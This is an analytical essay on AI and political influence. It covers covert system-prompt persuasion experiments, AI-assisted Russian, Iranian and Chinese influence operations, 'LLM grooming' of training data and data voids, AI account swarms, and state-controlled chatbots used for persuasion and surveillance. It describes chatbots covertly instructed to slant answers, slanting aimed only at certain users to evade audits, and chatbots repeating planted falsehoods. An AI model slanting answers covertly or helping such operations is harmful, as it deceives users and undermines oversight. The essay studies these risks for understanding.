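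The chatbots' apparent advantage depends on an uneven comparison. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video advertisement's effect would survive outside an experiment, where viewers pay less attention. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 percent. They did not reduce the chatbots' effect, although they found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants did. With the median answer, the advertisement's lasting effect would be 0.7 points, and it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Newer models might narrow that gap, since they have outperformed advertisements in later experiments.

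Chatbot outreach is also hard to expand. The survey site had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 additional supporters. Showing the paid invitation on Meta's platforms to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 if they all responded as the first 8,000 or so did.

Outreach of this kind may also damage the sender's reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People judged contact more harshly when its stated aim was to persuade them or when a chatbot rather than a human would conduct it. Both features also lowered trust in the organisation responsible. The use of AI did not measurably reduce people's willingness to take part. All these results are reactions to descriptions rather than to actual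 conversations.

A government that controls a popular chatbot has none of these recruitment costs and could add a covert instruction for almost nothing. One percentage point of ten million users is 100,000 people, which would matter in a close referendum. However, the one-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. It also comes from people who were paid to keep talking and who saw a home page that steered them towards economics.

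### A more determined developer

Some features of the experiment by Velez and colleagues probably made covert persuasion easier than usual, especially the choice of UBI and the suggestions to talk about economics.

Other features also limited the effect. The researchers changed only the system prompt and deliberately kept the instruction mild. They did not train the model to persuade, though Hackenburg and colleagues had found that training made open-weight models noticeably more persuasive in open conversations. They also did not feed the chatbot slanted sources to give the UBI arguments extra support. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more wary.

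A developer could also slant answers on many subjects in the same direction, so that almost every user would encounter some of them. Nobody has measured how that would affect a person's general political outlook. Velez and colleagues point out that slanting more answers would also give auditors more chances to catch the bias, because they can ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and see when its answers change. An audit is harder when the chatbot is instructed to slant its answers only for certain users or only during a long conversation.

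Eight weeks is short compared with the years people may spend with one assistant. The weekly surveys give no reason to expect the effect to accumulate, but they cannot rule out slow growth, and the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small. Participants were also free to use other chatbots, newspapers and search engines throughout. Users without a rival model would find it harder to leave and could not check what they had read against another chatbot's answer.

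## Have AI-assisted influence operations changed opinions?

A government without a popular chatbot of its own can still use language models to write posts, articles and comments for an influence operation. AI companies have caught many operators doing this. Their reports describe what the operators produced and sometimes how many people saw it, but no published study appears to have measured whether such an operation changed its audience's opinions. The closest evidence comes from Russian Twitter accounts around the 2016 American election, when people still wrote the posts.

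### Russian accounts on Twitter

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds from April to November 2016. The Internet Research Agency was closely linked to the Russian government, and its staff posed as Americans online. The researchers estimate that at least 32 million American users could have seen posts from Russian-sponsored accounts in the eight months before the presidential election.

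Most respondents saw few of the Russian agency's posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of all exposure to the Russian posts, and the median respondent received none that month. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats and independents.

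Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian posts in people's feeds and changes in their positions on issues, polarisation or vote. One likely reason is that the posts went mainly to people who already supported Donald Trump, the candidate Russia favoured. But by election day, 75 to 80 percent of the exposure came from retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that respondents followed, so these people had mostly not gone looking for Russian content.

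The study measured which posts appeared in people's feeds, not whether people read them. The researchers did not assign exposure at random, and 15 heavily exposed people are too few to show what constant exposure does. The study did not cover Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. It also did not cover the Democratic emails that Russia stole and leaked, which reached voters largely through the news.

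Christopher Bail and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2020. They surveyed Twitter users in late 2017 and found no evidence that interacting with the agency's accounts substantially affected six political attitudes and behaviours. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* reports their explanation that the users who interacted with these accounts were already polarised. It also cites a working paper that found users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's bots contacted them, though this is only a correlation. Eady and colleagues point out that Bail's data cover a single month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the Russian accounts.

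These results make a large effect on the average Twitter user unlikely, but a shift of a fraction of a percentage point would have been too small to detect, and a shift that small can decide a very close election.

### What AI changes in an operation

The most obvious change is that influence operations need less labor. At its height, the Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week with a staff of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A language model can write that much text in minutes. Somebody still has to run the accounts, but operators have begun to automate that work too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that one Chinese group asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms and manage interactions there.

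AI also removes the language mistakes that used to give foreign operators away. The website of a fake Russian research institute called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", evidently because a machine had translated the article from a Slavic language in which *svetofor* means traffic light. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) found that OpenAI's models had not written this article, but that the same operators used ChatGPT for their social media posts and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian.

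Older campaigns often posted the same message from many accounts, partly because people tend to believe claims they have seen repeatedly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when a model rewords the message for each account. Readers still see the claim repeatedly, but they and the platforms have more trouble recognising the posts as copies.

A model can also answer people, and chatbots have changed minds in experiments where people agreed to talk to them. An operation that held thousands of such conversations through false accounts might therefore achieve more than one that only posts. Most uses that companies have disclosed are cruder. KPBS (2025) describes an operation that had ChatGPT write both a post and the comments under it, so that the post seemed to attract real interest.

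Ben Nimmo, who investigated influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more content and translate it, but doesn't help them distribute it to an audience, which is their main difficulty.

### How persuasive is AI-written propaganda?

In an early test, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write articles making the same claims as real articles from covert propaganda campaigns. About 24 percent of Americans who read no article agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 percent of those who read the original and nearly 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions or discarded the worst articles, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the originals. The experiment showed that even an old model could write serviceable propaganda,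 but participants did not choose what they read, and they gave their opinions immediately afterwards.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a real operation, DC Weekly, which presented itself as an American news site but belonged to a Russian network that spread false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. The site copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when its operators began using a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. The date is clear because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that an article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively.

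The researchers collected 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in a busy earlier period. They chose that period because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing against those months would have made the increase look larger. They cannot rule out that the operators hired staff or changed their plans at the same time.

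The range of material grew as well. DC Weekly had relied on a few highly partisan sites whose articles already had the right tone. With AI it could translate Russian state media and add cynicism to mainstream reports. To measure topic diversity, Wack and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates what share of each article concerns each of 28 topics, and then calculated the entropy of those shares:

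H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article about one topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as an article divides its text more evenly among topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows only that individual articles mixed more topics, because a site that published single-topic articles on every subject would still score zero. The wider choice of sources is therefore better evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

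In a survey experiment, DC Weekly's AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as its earlier ones, and respondents found the site no less credible. So the operators more than doubled their output without an apparent loss of quality. But the respondents were not DC Weekly's readers, and the study does not show whether publishing more articles brought the site more readers. The routine articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper. The site's greatest success was an invented story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress.

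### Operations disclosed in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and describes how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reports that none of the operations in OpenAI's first such disclosure, in 2024, scored above 2. Some later ones have scored higher:

| Operators and disclosure | Activity | Known audience | Rating |
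|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, 2025 | Tweets by false American accounts | 150–350 views per tweet, no likes | 1 |
| Chinese, June 2026 | Comments and cartoons about American tariffs and technology | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Russian, August 2026 | Posts promoting a fake research institute | Few views, but 10,000–20,000 followers for some Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Iranian, October 2026 | Social media comments | Few views, likes or replies | 2 |
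| Iranian, October 2026 | Almost 100 articles under false names | About a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Russian, October 2026 | Forged documents, a hoax on schools, a front organisation | Press coverage and a response from a European politician | 5 |

The first row comes from OpenAI (2025). All the audience figures are counts of views, followers or reactions, and none of the disclosures includes a measure of opinion.

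In the August case, the fake institute called itself the International Burke Institute and claimed to be based in Israel. It listed famous scholars as its experts and published a "sovereignty index" that praised Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere online. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three of the listed experts had worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and had never heard of the institute. The operators used AI to help advertise the institute in several languages, but the deception relied on stolen articles and names.

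OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes the October cases. The Russian operators, who mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes the episode that led to the high rating. According to the operators' reports, they posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

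The forged email traveled remarkably far, but this is weak evidence of persuasion. The politician probably needed little convincing. The operators also had reason to exaggerate in reports to their bosses, and OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had not caused.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. This may be the clearest case of AI giving operators access to an audience, though the size of that audience is unknown. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites an outlet with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but most of them may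 never have seen the articles.

OpenAI found that, among the operations it investigated, those that placed stories in established media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. The Iranian operators tried both methods, and their articles spread further than their comments. Editors who accept a false story give it an audience and a reputation that a new account lacks.

Company disclosures are a biased sample of influence operations. OpenAI can see only operators who use its models, and it notes in its June report that China's strategy emphasises open-weight models that operators run themselves. A careful operation using such models would leave no record with any AI company. OpenAI also has a stake in some of these cases. One of the Chinese campaigns in the June report blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts linked to the other falsely claimed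 that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data. The company still concluded that both campaigns had achieved very little.

### Planting stories for chatbots to repeat

Operators can also publish material in the hope that other people's chatbots will pass it on. Unlike using a model to write propaganda, this needs no access to the chatbot, and people may write all of the text. It also differs from the older influence of state media on pretraining text, which seems to have been unintended.

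The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, which the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* describes it as more than 190 websites that published over 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024. The sites seem to have been meant more for models to train on than for people to read, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard audited ten chatbots in 2025 and found that they repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

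NewsGuard had found almost the same share a year earlier. The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns* describes that audit, which also covered ten chatbots and false stories from Russian-affiliated websites. The two audits tested different claims, so we can't tell from them whether the problem grew. Neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter such claims, because the auditors asked about stories they already knew to be false.

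Researchers who tested four popular chatbots on Kremlin-linked claims later in 2025 found a much lower rate, with 5 percent of answers repeating disinformation. They found little evidence of successful grooming and proposed a simpler explanation, that chatbots cite propaganda sites mainly when little else exists on a subject, a gap called a data void. For example, someone who asks about an obscure village in Ukraine may get a propaganda site's version because no reliable outlet has written about it.

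What a government could gain depends on which explanation is right. If volume alone were enough, a state could change chatbots' answers on any subject by publishing millions of pages, but if the tactic works only in data voids, those pages would achieve little on subjects that journalists have covered well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) supports the second explanation. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it, and all of them rejected the premise. The attack was major news, so accurate reports were easy to find. Still, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that some chatbots were citing a Russian outlet under European Union sanctions.

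A new accusation creates its own data void, because nobody has had time to check it. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video in which a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, accused him of sexual abuse. The video was probably made with AI. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, in 2024.

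The next morning, according to NewsGuard, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. So did Google's AI Overview, the summary shown above search results, which cited pages that did not mention the matter. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student* (2026), a fact check published on 21 October, the real former student said that he was not the man in the video.

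The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* argues that the claim carried more authority as a chatbot's answer than as a post. It also doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots, which may have picked up a video meant for people. The chatbots repeated the claim within a day, so they must have found it through web searches. A developer can therefore limit the damage by having the chatbot warn users when it finds only a few weak sources, as many search engines already do.

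It is unclear how many voters got one of these answers or believed it. Most people who asked had probably already heard the accusation, so the chatbots would mainly have confirmed it. That could still matter, because someone who doubts a video on X may ask a chatbot to check it. Researchers could measure this effect by showing people a false video, letting some of them consult a chatbot that repeats the claim, and comparing how many in each group believe it.

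### Swarms, supply and demand

Researchers disagree about whether better AI will make influence operations much more effective. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, remember earlier conversations and coordinate with little human supervision. A swarm could join an online community, learn how its members talk, and test many versions of a message to see which works. The accounts could also agree with each other in public, making a fringe opinion look popular. People often look to what others seem to think when forming opinions, so a swarm might influence them even if its arguments don't persuade them.

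This is mainly a forecast from what AI agents can already do and from research on social influence. The operations in OpenAI's 2026 disclosures fall well short of it. Their accounts mostly posted short comments that people had requested in batches, and few real users replied.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears of this kind are overblown. The internet already holds far more misinformation than anyone reads, so adding more should change little. They think demand limits how much misinformation people consume. Most people pay it little attention, and the minority who consume a lot of it already want it and can easily find it. They also doubt that more polished or personal messages would make much difference, since propagandists could already make false stories look credible and tailoring messages has had small effects.

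Most of the evidence fits their argument. Exposure to the Russian accounts in 2016 was concentrated among a few people, most AI-written posts attract almost no attention, and DC Weekly's greater output has no known effect on its readership. Higher volume could partly make up for small audiences, since 10,000 tweets with 150 to 350 views each would get 1.5 to 3.5 million views in total. But many of these views would probably come from the same few people or from other automated accounts.

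The argument is weaker where people encounter propaganda without seeking it. Most of the Russian posts in 2016 reached users through accounts they had chosen to follow for other reasons, and a swarm that won a community's trust could spread material in the same way. The argument is weaker still for data voids, which are topics with little reliable text. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new accusation already wants an answer, and one false story can matter because so little competes with it.

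Data that platforms already hold could settle part of the dispute. If readers' attention limits an operation's reach, doubling its output should gain few additional real readers, and the average number of views per post should fall by almost half. If the supply of posts is the limit, total readership should roughly double. A platform that finds an operation could also compare how many views its posts got from real users before and after the operators adopted AI, as Wack and colleagues did for the number of articles.

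Measuring an operation's effect on opinions would require an experiment. A platform that had detected an operation could hide its posts immediately from a random half of users and a little later from the rest, then survey both groups. Many platforms would refuse to do this because they would knowingly be leaving some people exposed for a time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point difference in support for a policy that about half the public favours, researchers would need some 39,000 people in each group, compared with 1,496 respondents in total in the Twitter study. They would need fewer if they knew participants' earlier views.

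Even a large experiment of this kind could miss the effect that Schroeder and colleagues fear, because users who saw the posts would talk to users who did not. Researchers would have to compare whole communities. They could recruit volunteers for many small discussion forums, tell them that some members might be AI, and add a coordinated group of AI accounts to half the forums at random. They would then ask the volunteers what they believed and what they thought most other people believed. If the AI accounts changed volunteers' impressions of what most people believed, and the volunteers' own opinions later moved the same way, the warning about swarms would have solid support. If the volunteers mostly ignored the AI accounts, even after weeks in the same forum, the result would favour Simon, Altay and Mercier's view.

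## Would control of every available model give a government more power at home?

Most participants in the chatbot experiments lived in countries with a free press and could consult a rival model. China's government has largely removed that option by licensing domestic chatbots and blocking the leading foreign ones. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others, have also intervened in language models or tried to develop their own to suit the government's politics. A state that controlled every model people could use for search, school and work could slant all of them in the same direction for years. Nobody has measured how that would affect public opinion. The closest evidence comes from schools, which also reach people for years under official direction.

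### Chatbot use in China

More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI in the first half of 2026, according to official figures in Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). A year earlier there were 515 million. In the latest survey, 76 percent of users said they asked AI questions, 48 percent used it for images or video, and 38 percent used it to work with text. Wang's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026), adds that people used general assistants and AI office tools more than twice as often as a year before.

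Doubao, the largest service, had over 382 million monthly users, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). In a survey by S&P Global (2026), Doubao and DeepSeek led the Chinese market, and four other Chinese services each reached at least a fifth of AI users. Many people therefore use more than one assistant, but the same rules apply to all of these services. China Daily (2025) reports that more than 90 percent of users named a domestic model as their first choice. Because ChatGPT and Gemini are blocked in China, that figure doesn't show what users would choose in an open market.

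Chinese users seem to trust AI with reservations. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) cites nationally representative evidence of "vigilant trust", in which people expect a lot from AI but are aware of its risks. The evidence covers AI in general, and someone who worries about invented facts or leaked personal data may never suspect a political slant.

Some people in China do use foreign models. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) draws on a survey of ChatGPT and DeepSeek users there. Anyone with a suitable computer and some skill can also run a foreign open-weight model, though no reliable count exists of how many do. Access probably varies a lot by region. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC (2026)) describes evidence that very few people in Xinjiang use VPNs and that connections to sites such as Google mostly fail. It could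 not tell whether the government had blocked the VPNs or people were too afraid to use them.

### A new politics textbook

Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced a new high-school politics textbook with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen et al., 2017) measured whether it worked. Provinces adopted the book in different years, and only for students who were just starting high school. Students in the same province who started just before and just after the change therefore spent three years on different books.

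The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013 and compared them with this equation:

attitude = cohort + province + β × new textbook + error

The cohort term accounts for anything that affected a whole year group across China, and the province term for lasting differences between provinces. β is the effect of the textbook. Suppose trust in officials rose by 0.3 points between two year groups in a province that changed textbooks, and by 0.1 points between the same year groups in provinces that did not. The estimated effect would be 0.2 points.

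The new book moved students' views of government, democracy and markets by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in the intended direction. Students who had used it trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unrestrained democracy. Their trust in banks, non-governmental organisations and people in general did not change, so the book had not made them more trusting across the board. The median persuasion rate was 8 percent, and the rate exceeded 20 percent for more than a quarter of the outcomes.

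Other parts of the reform failed. The book did not significantly strengthen national identity, and support for protecting the environment may have fallen slightly, perhaps because students thought protection would slow economic growth. Students' political activity did not change significantly either, though they had few opportunities to take part in politics.

These students should have been hard to persuade, because they attended one of China's most liberal universities, knew that the Communist Party chose what schools taught, and could read other views online. The effects were similar among science students, whose university admission depended little on the politics exam, although the effect on their views of markets was not significant. Cantoni and colleagues also found no significant difference in the book's effect between students who followed foreign media and those who didn't, though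 the comparison may have missed a moderate difference. If rival sources did so little to protect these students, a government might gain less than expected by eliminating the last rival sources.

The study compares one official textbook with another, so it measures only what the government gained by improving its teaching. The effect of official schooling as a whole could be much larger. Comparing two official textbooks may also explain why the persuasion rate is so far below the 44.8 percent for the Beijing students who received uncensored access and encouragement to use it.

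Cantoni and colleagues also estimated how the change in attitudes might affect behaviour. In a separate survey of educated people in China, those who trusted local officials more were less likely to have joined a demonstration or refused to pay taxes. If the trust students gained from the textbook had the same effect, they would be 15 to 20 percent less likely to do either. Only about 3 percent of those surveyed had demonstrated, so the reduction in demonstrating would be about half a percentage point. The calculation assumes that trust reduces protest, but people may trust officials less because they have protested.

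### Childhood under the Nazis

Nazi schooling came closer to a monopoly. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for its effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, which covered about 5,300 people of German descent in 264 towns and cities. The study counted people as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale for each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

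Among Germans born in the 1930s, the share of committed antisemites was 5.8 percentage points higher than the 3.6 percent among everyone else, after adjustment for education and other characteristics. This cohort was also more hostile to Jews on average. The change had outlasted the Nazi regime by more than fifty years, and the West Germans in the cohort had spent most of that time in a democracy with a free press.

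The effect depended heavily on what local people already believed. Voigtländer and Voth measured older prejudice by the vote share of antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the share of committed antisemites was about 4.4 points higher among people born in the 1930s, but only about 0.4 points higher among everyone else, which is indistinguishable from zero. This matches the finding that Nazi radio increased denunciations most in cities that had a pogrom in the Middle Ages.

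Voigtländer and Voth think that schools and the Hitler Youth were mainly responsible. The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head did not help predict where the increase was largest. But the regime changed schools everywhere at once, so there were no German children with ordinary schooling for comparison. People born in the 1930s also shared a childhood of bombing, defeat and hunger. The war could have contributed, though it would not easily explain on its own why the increase was concentrated in places with a long history of antisemitic voting.

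People born in the 1920s were also more hostile on average, but among the men there was no increase in committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men had died in the war, many as volunteers in the Waffen-SS. In support of this, they found fewer surviving men of that age in places with more antisemitic activity.

A chatbot that children use for homework comes closest to these cases, because it reaches them when they are young and have to learn the material. The comparison is weaker for adults, because they mostly ask chatbots about things other than politics, while a textbook covers politics whether or not the student is interested. Covert arguments in everyday chatbot use moved the people they reached by about 0.07 SD, less than the typical effect of three years with the new textbook. But those arguments concerned a single policy over eight weeks, and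 a state could attempt far more over a person's whole education.

### Why a monopoly might gain a great deal

The argument for large gains starts with the number of people a government could reach. Hundreds of millions of people in China already choose to ask chatbots questions.

Control of every model would also make it harder to notice what each one leaves out. Liu and colleagues draw on theories of protest in which joining is dangerous if few others turn up, and people who hide their opinions cannot tell how many others share them. Public information about a strike or a scandal helps because everyone who sees it knows that others have seen it too. If a chatbot leaves out the strike, its user learns neither that it happened nor that other people are angry. In an open market, somebody can compare two chatbots' answers and publish the difference. If every permitted model has the same gap,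 a user who checks Doubao's answer against DeepSeek's may take their agreement as confirmation.

People might also come to depend on one adviser. Someone whose assistant has been right about medicine, tax forms and spreadsheets for years has some reason to believe it about politics. Claude's influence fell as the quiz experiment went on, but it misled people far more often than a state chatbot would need to.

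Two well-known arguments that AI could concentrate power give persuasion a limited part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists persuasion with weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks as abilities that a small group might keep for itself, but much of its argument concerns obedience. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and AI systems loyal only to the ruler might replace these people. Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, quotes the same worry, that the limits of what people are willing to do to each other restrain today's autocracies but would not restrain AI-enabled ones.

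*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower process that no one needs to plan. States and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces people, that need shrinks, and those who control the economy can use their wealth to shape culture and politics. Persuasion is one part of this process, but people could lose influence even if their opinions never changed.

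If this argument is right, changing people's minds matters most while a government still depends on its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Such a government gains a good deal when they support it, or at least believe that resistance is hopeless. A government that could do without them would have less reason to care what they think.

### Monitoring through conversations

Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can give the government information about the people who use it, because its developer can keep everything they type. People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and quarrels with officials, sometimes before telling anyone else. A state that can demand these records could use them to find likely organisers or to see which grievances are spreading in which city.

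The nearest evidence is *AI-tocracy*, a study of Chinese government contracts for facial recognition. It found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest and that the purchases reduced later unrest. No comparable study exists for chatbot records. Such records could be more useful than camera footage because they may show what a person intends to do, but cameras also work on people who say nothing.

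China already filters private messages automatically. In September 2025, a live broadcast caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and long life. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who afterwards joked about "immortality" to a colleague. The message disappeared from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it.

Finding the few dangerous users among hundreds of millions is much harder than blocking a word. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) argues that a ruler using any system to predict threats must choose a threshold. With a low threshold, the police harass many harmless people and create resentment, while with a high one they miss real threats. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 10,000 of 700 million users is planning a protest, and a system correctly flags 90 percent of them but also flags 1 percent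 of everyone else. It would flag 63,000 organisers and about seven million other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be an organiser.

The government could have human reviewers or a second system check the flagged accounts, and it might not mind frightening some innocent people. It would also avoid most of the problem if it used the records only in aggregate. Officials could learn from a sudden rise in questions about unpaid wages in one city even if the system misread many individual conversations, and they could respond by paying the workers or sending police.

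### The ruler's information problem

Surveillance and censorship also make people hide what the ruler wants to know. Because people censor themselves, their country's data contain less useful information for training AI. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

An earlier draft of Yang's paper tested the idea with an experiment and data on censorship in China (its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). AI was less accurate at identifying what to censor where past censorship and repression had been heavier. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed what they really thought and the government most needed the AI to work. More data did not easily solve the problem.

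Data from freer countries can partly make up for this. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) warns that information from democracies helps autocracies train AI for repression. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, thinks the help is limited because people in China criticise the government in puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on foreign platforms. Law cites simulations in which adding foreign data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. Both points can be true if foreign data improve the censor's model but leave it less accurate than one trained on open debate at home. Law adds that human censors still decide ambiguous cases, so automation has not removed the cost of employing them.

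Because of the data problem, repression weakens a state's ability to detect unexpected opposition more than its ability to spread its own account. A filter needs honest data from the public to recognise new criticism, but a chatbot can repeat the official view of Tibet without such data. A developer can also train the chatbot to leave out events that the government already knows about.

Private conversations with chatbots might even be more honest than public posts. A person who would never criticise a mayor online may ask a chatbot how to complain about one. But people will be this candid only while they think nobody is reading. Once they hear that the police questioned someone about a chat, they will be more careful, and the records will become less informative. So if punishments become known, a government has to choose between using the records to punish people and using them to learn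 what people think.

Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) argues that autocracies struggle to collect good data because officials manipulate figures that affect their careers, and that machine learning will not fix this political problem. A government could bypass some of these officials by using chatbot records, which users produce directly. But if ministries use the same censored models as everyone else, their staff may get the official line when they need an accurate account of a failing policy.

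### Distrust, leaks and less useful answers

People often discount what they hear from the state, which should limit the power of an official chatbot. But the textbook in Cantoni and colleagues' study influenced students even though they knew who controlled it. Doubao and DeepSeek also look less official than a party newspaper, because they are commercial products that people use for ordinary tasks.

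An American experiment suggests that doubts about a chatbot's origin may do little to protect users from persuasion. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 adults debate either government surveillance or the effects of social media with a chatbot that argued against their view. Half read that a Chinese company had developed it and half that an American one had, but everyone talked to GPT-4o. Before the conversation, people who thought the chatbot was Chinese trusted it less, at least in the way they might trust a person. They still changed their minds about as much as the other group and did not argue back more. Participants with a defensive pride in their nation changed their minds less, whichever company they read about.

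The label named a company without accusing it of anything. A specific accusation of political bias did reduce persuasion in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but a government that controls the media can keep people from hearing such accusations about its own chatbots.

Foreign models and VPNs weaken a government's monopoly, but mostly for people who already want different information, as the Beijing students' lack of interest in free access suggests. Outside access matters more in a crisis, when a few well-informed people can pass on what many others suddenly want to know.

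Governments also can't hide what people experience directly. No chatbot could persuade residents sealed in their homes that there was no lockdown. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the Chinese protests against Covid restrictions in 2022 grew over months despite heavy censorship and ended in open criticism of the central leadership. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no slogan to block. These protests came before chatbots were widely used, so they show the limits of older methods. A state chatbot would probably have had more influence over what people in quiet cities thought was happening elsewhere.

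Political restrictions also make models less useful. In July 2026, CEIAS, a research institute, found that when asked about human rights, opposition or minorities in another country, some Chinese models often repeated China's official positions, sometimes without mentioning the other country. This is a serious defect for a company that studies foreign markets, and a nuisance even for a student writing about foreign politics. Such answers, along with refusals that go further than censorship requires, give people a reason to look for another model.

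In an open market, developers would lose users by restricting their models. Where every permitted model has similar restrictions, users have no better model to switch to, and their work suffers instead. Competition could still weaken control a little, because Chinese models differ in how often they refuse and users can move to the least restricted one. The government can respond by tightening the rules for every developer, but that makes it harder for its firms to sell their models abroad.

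### Experiments inside autocracies

No published experiment appears to have measured whether a state-controlled chatbot changes political opinions in an autocracy. The closest is a 2024 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* cites as evidence that Chinese government chatbots can make people more willing to take part in public affairs online. People can be willing to use an official service without agreeing with official views, though their use would give the government more contact with citizens and more information about them. Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek as one of their two models, but their participants were American, and the researchers chose what it argued.

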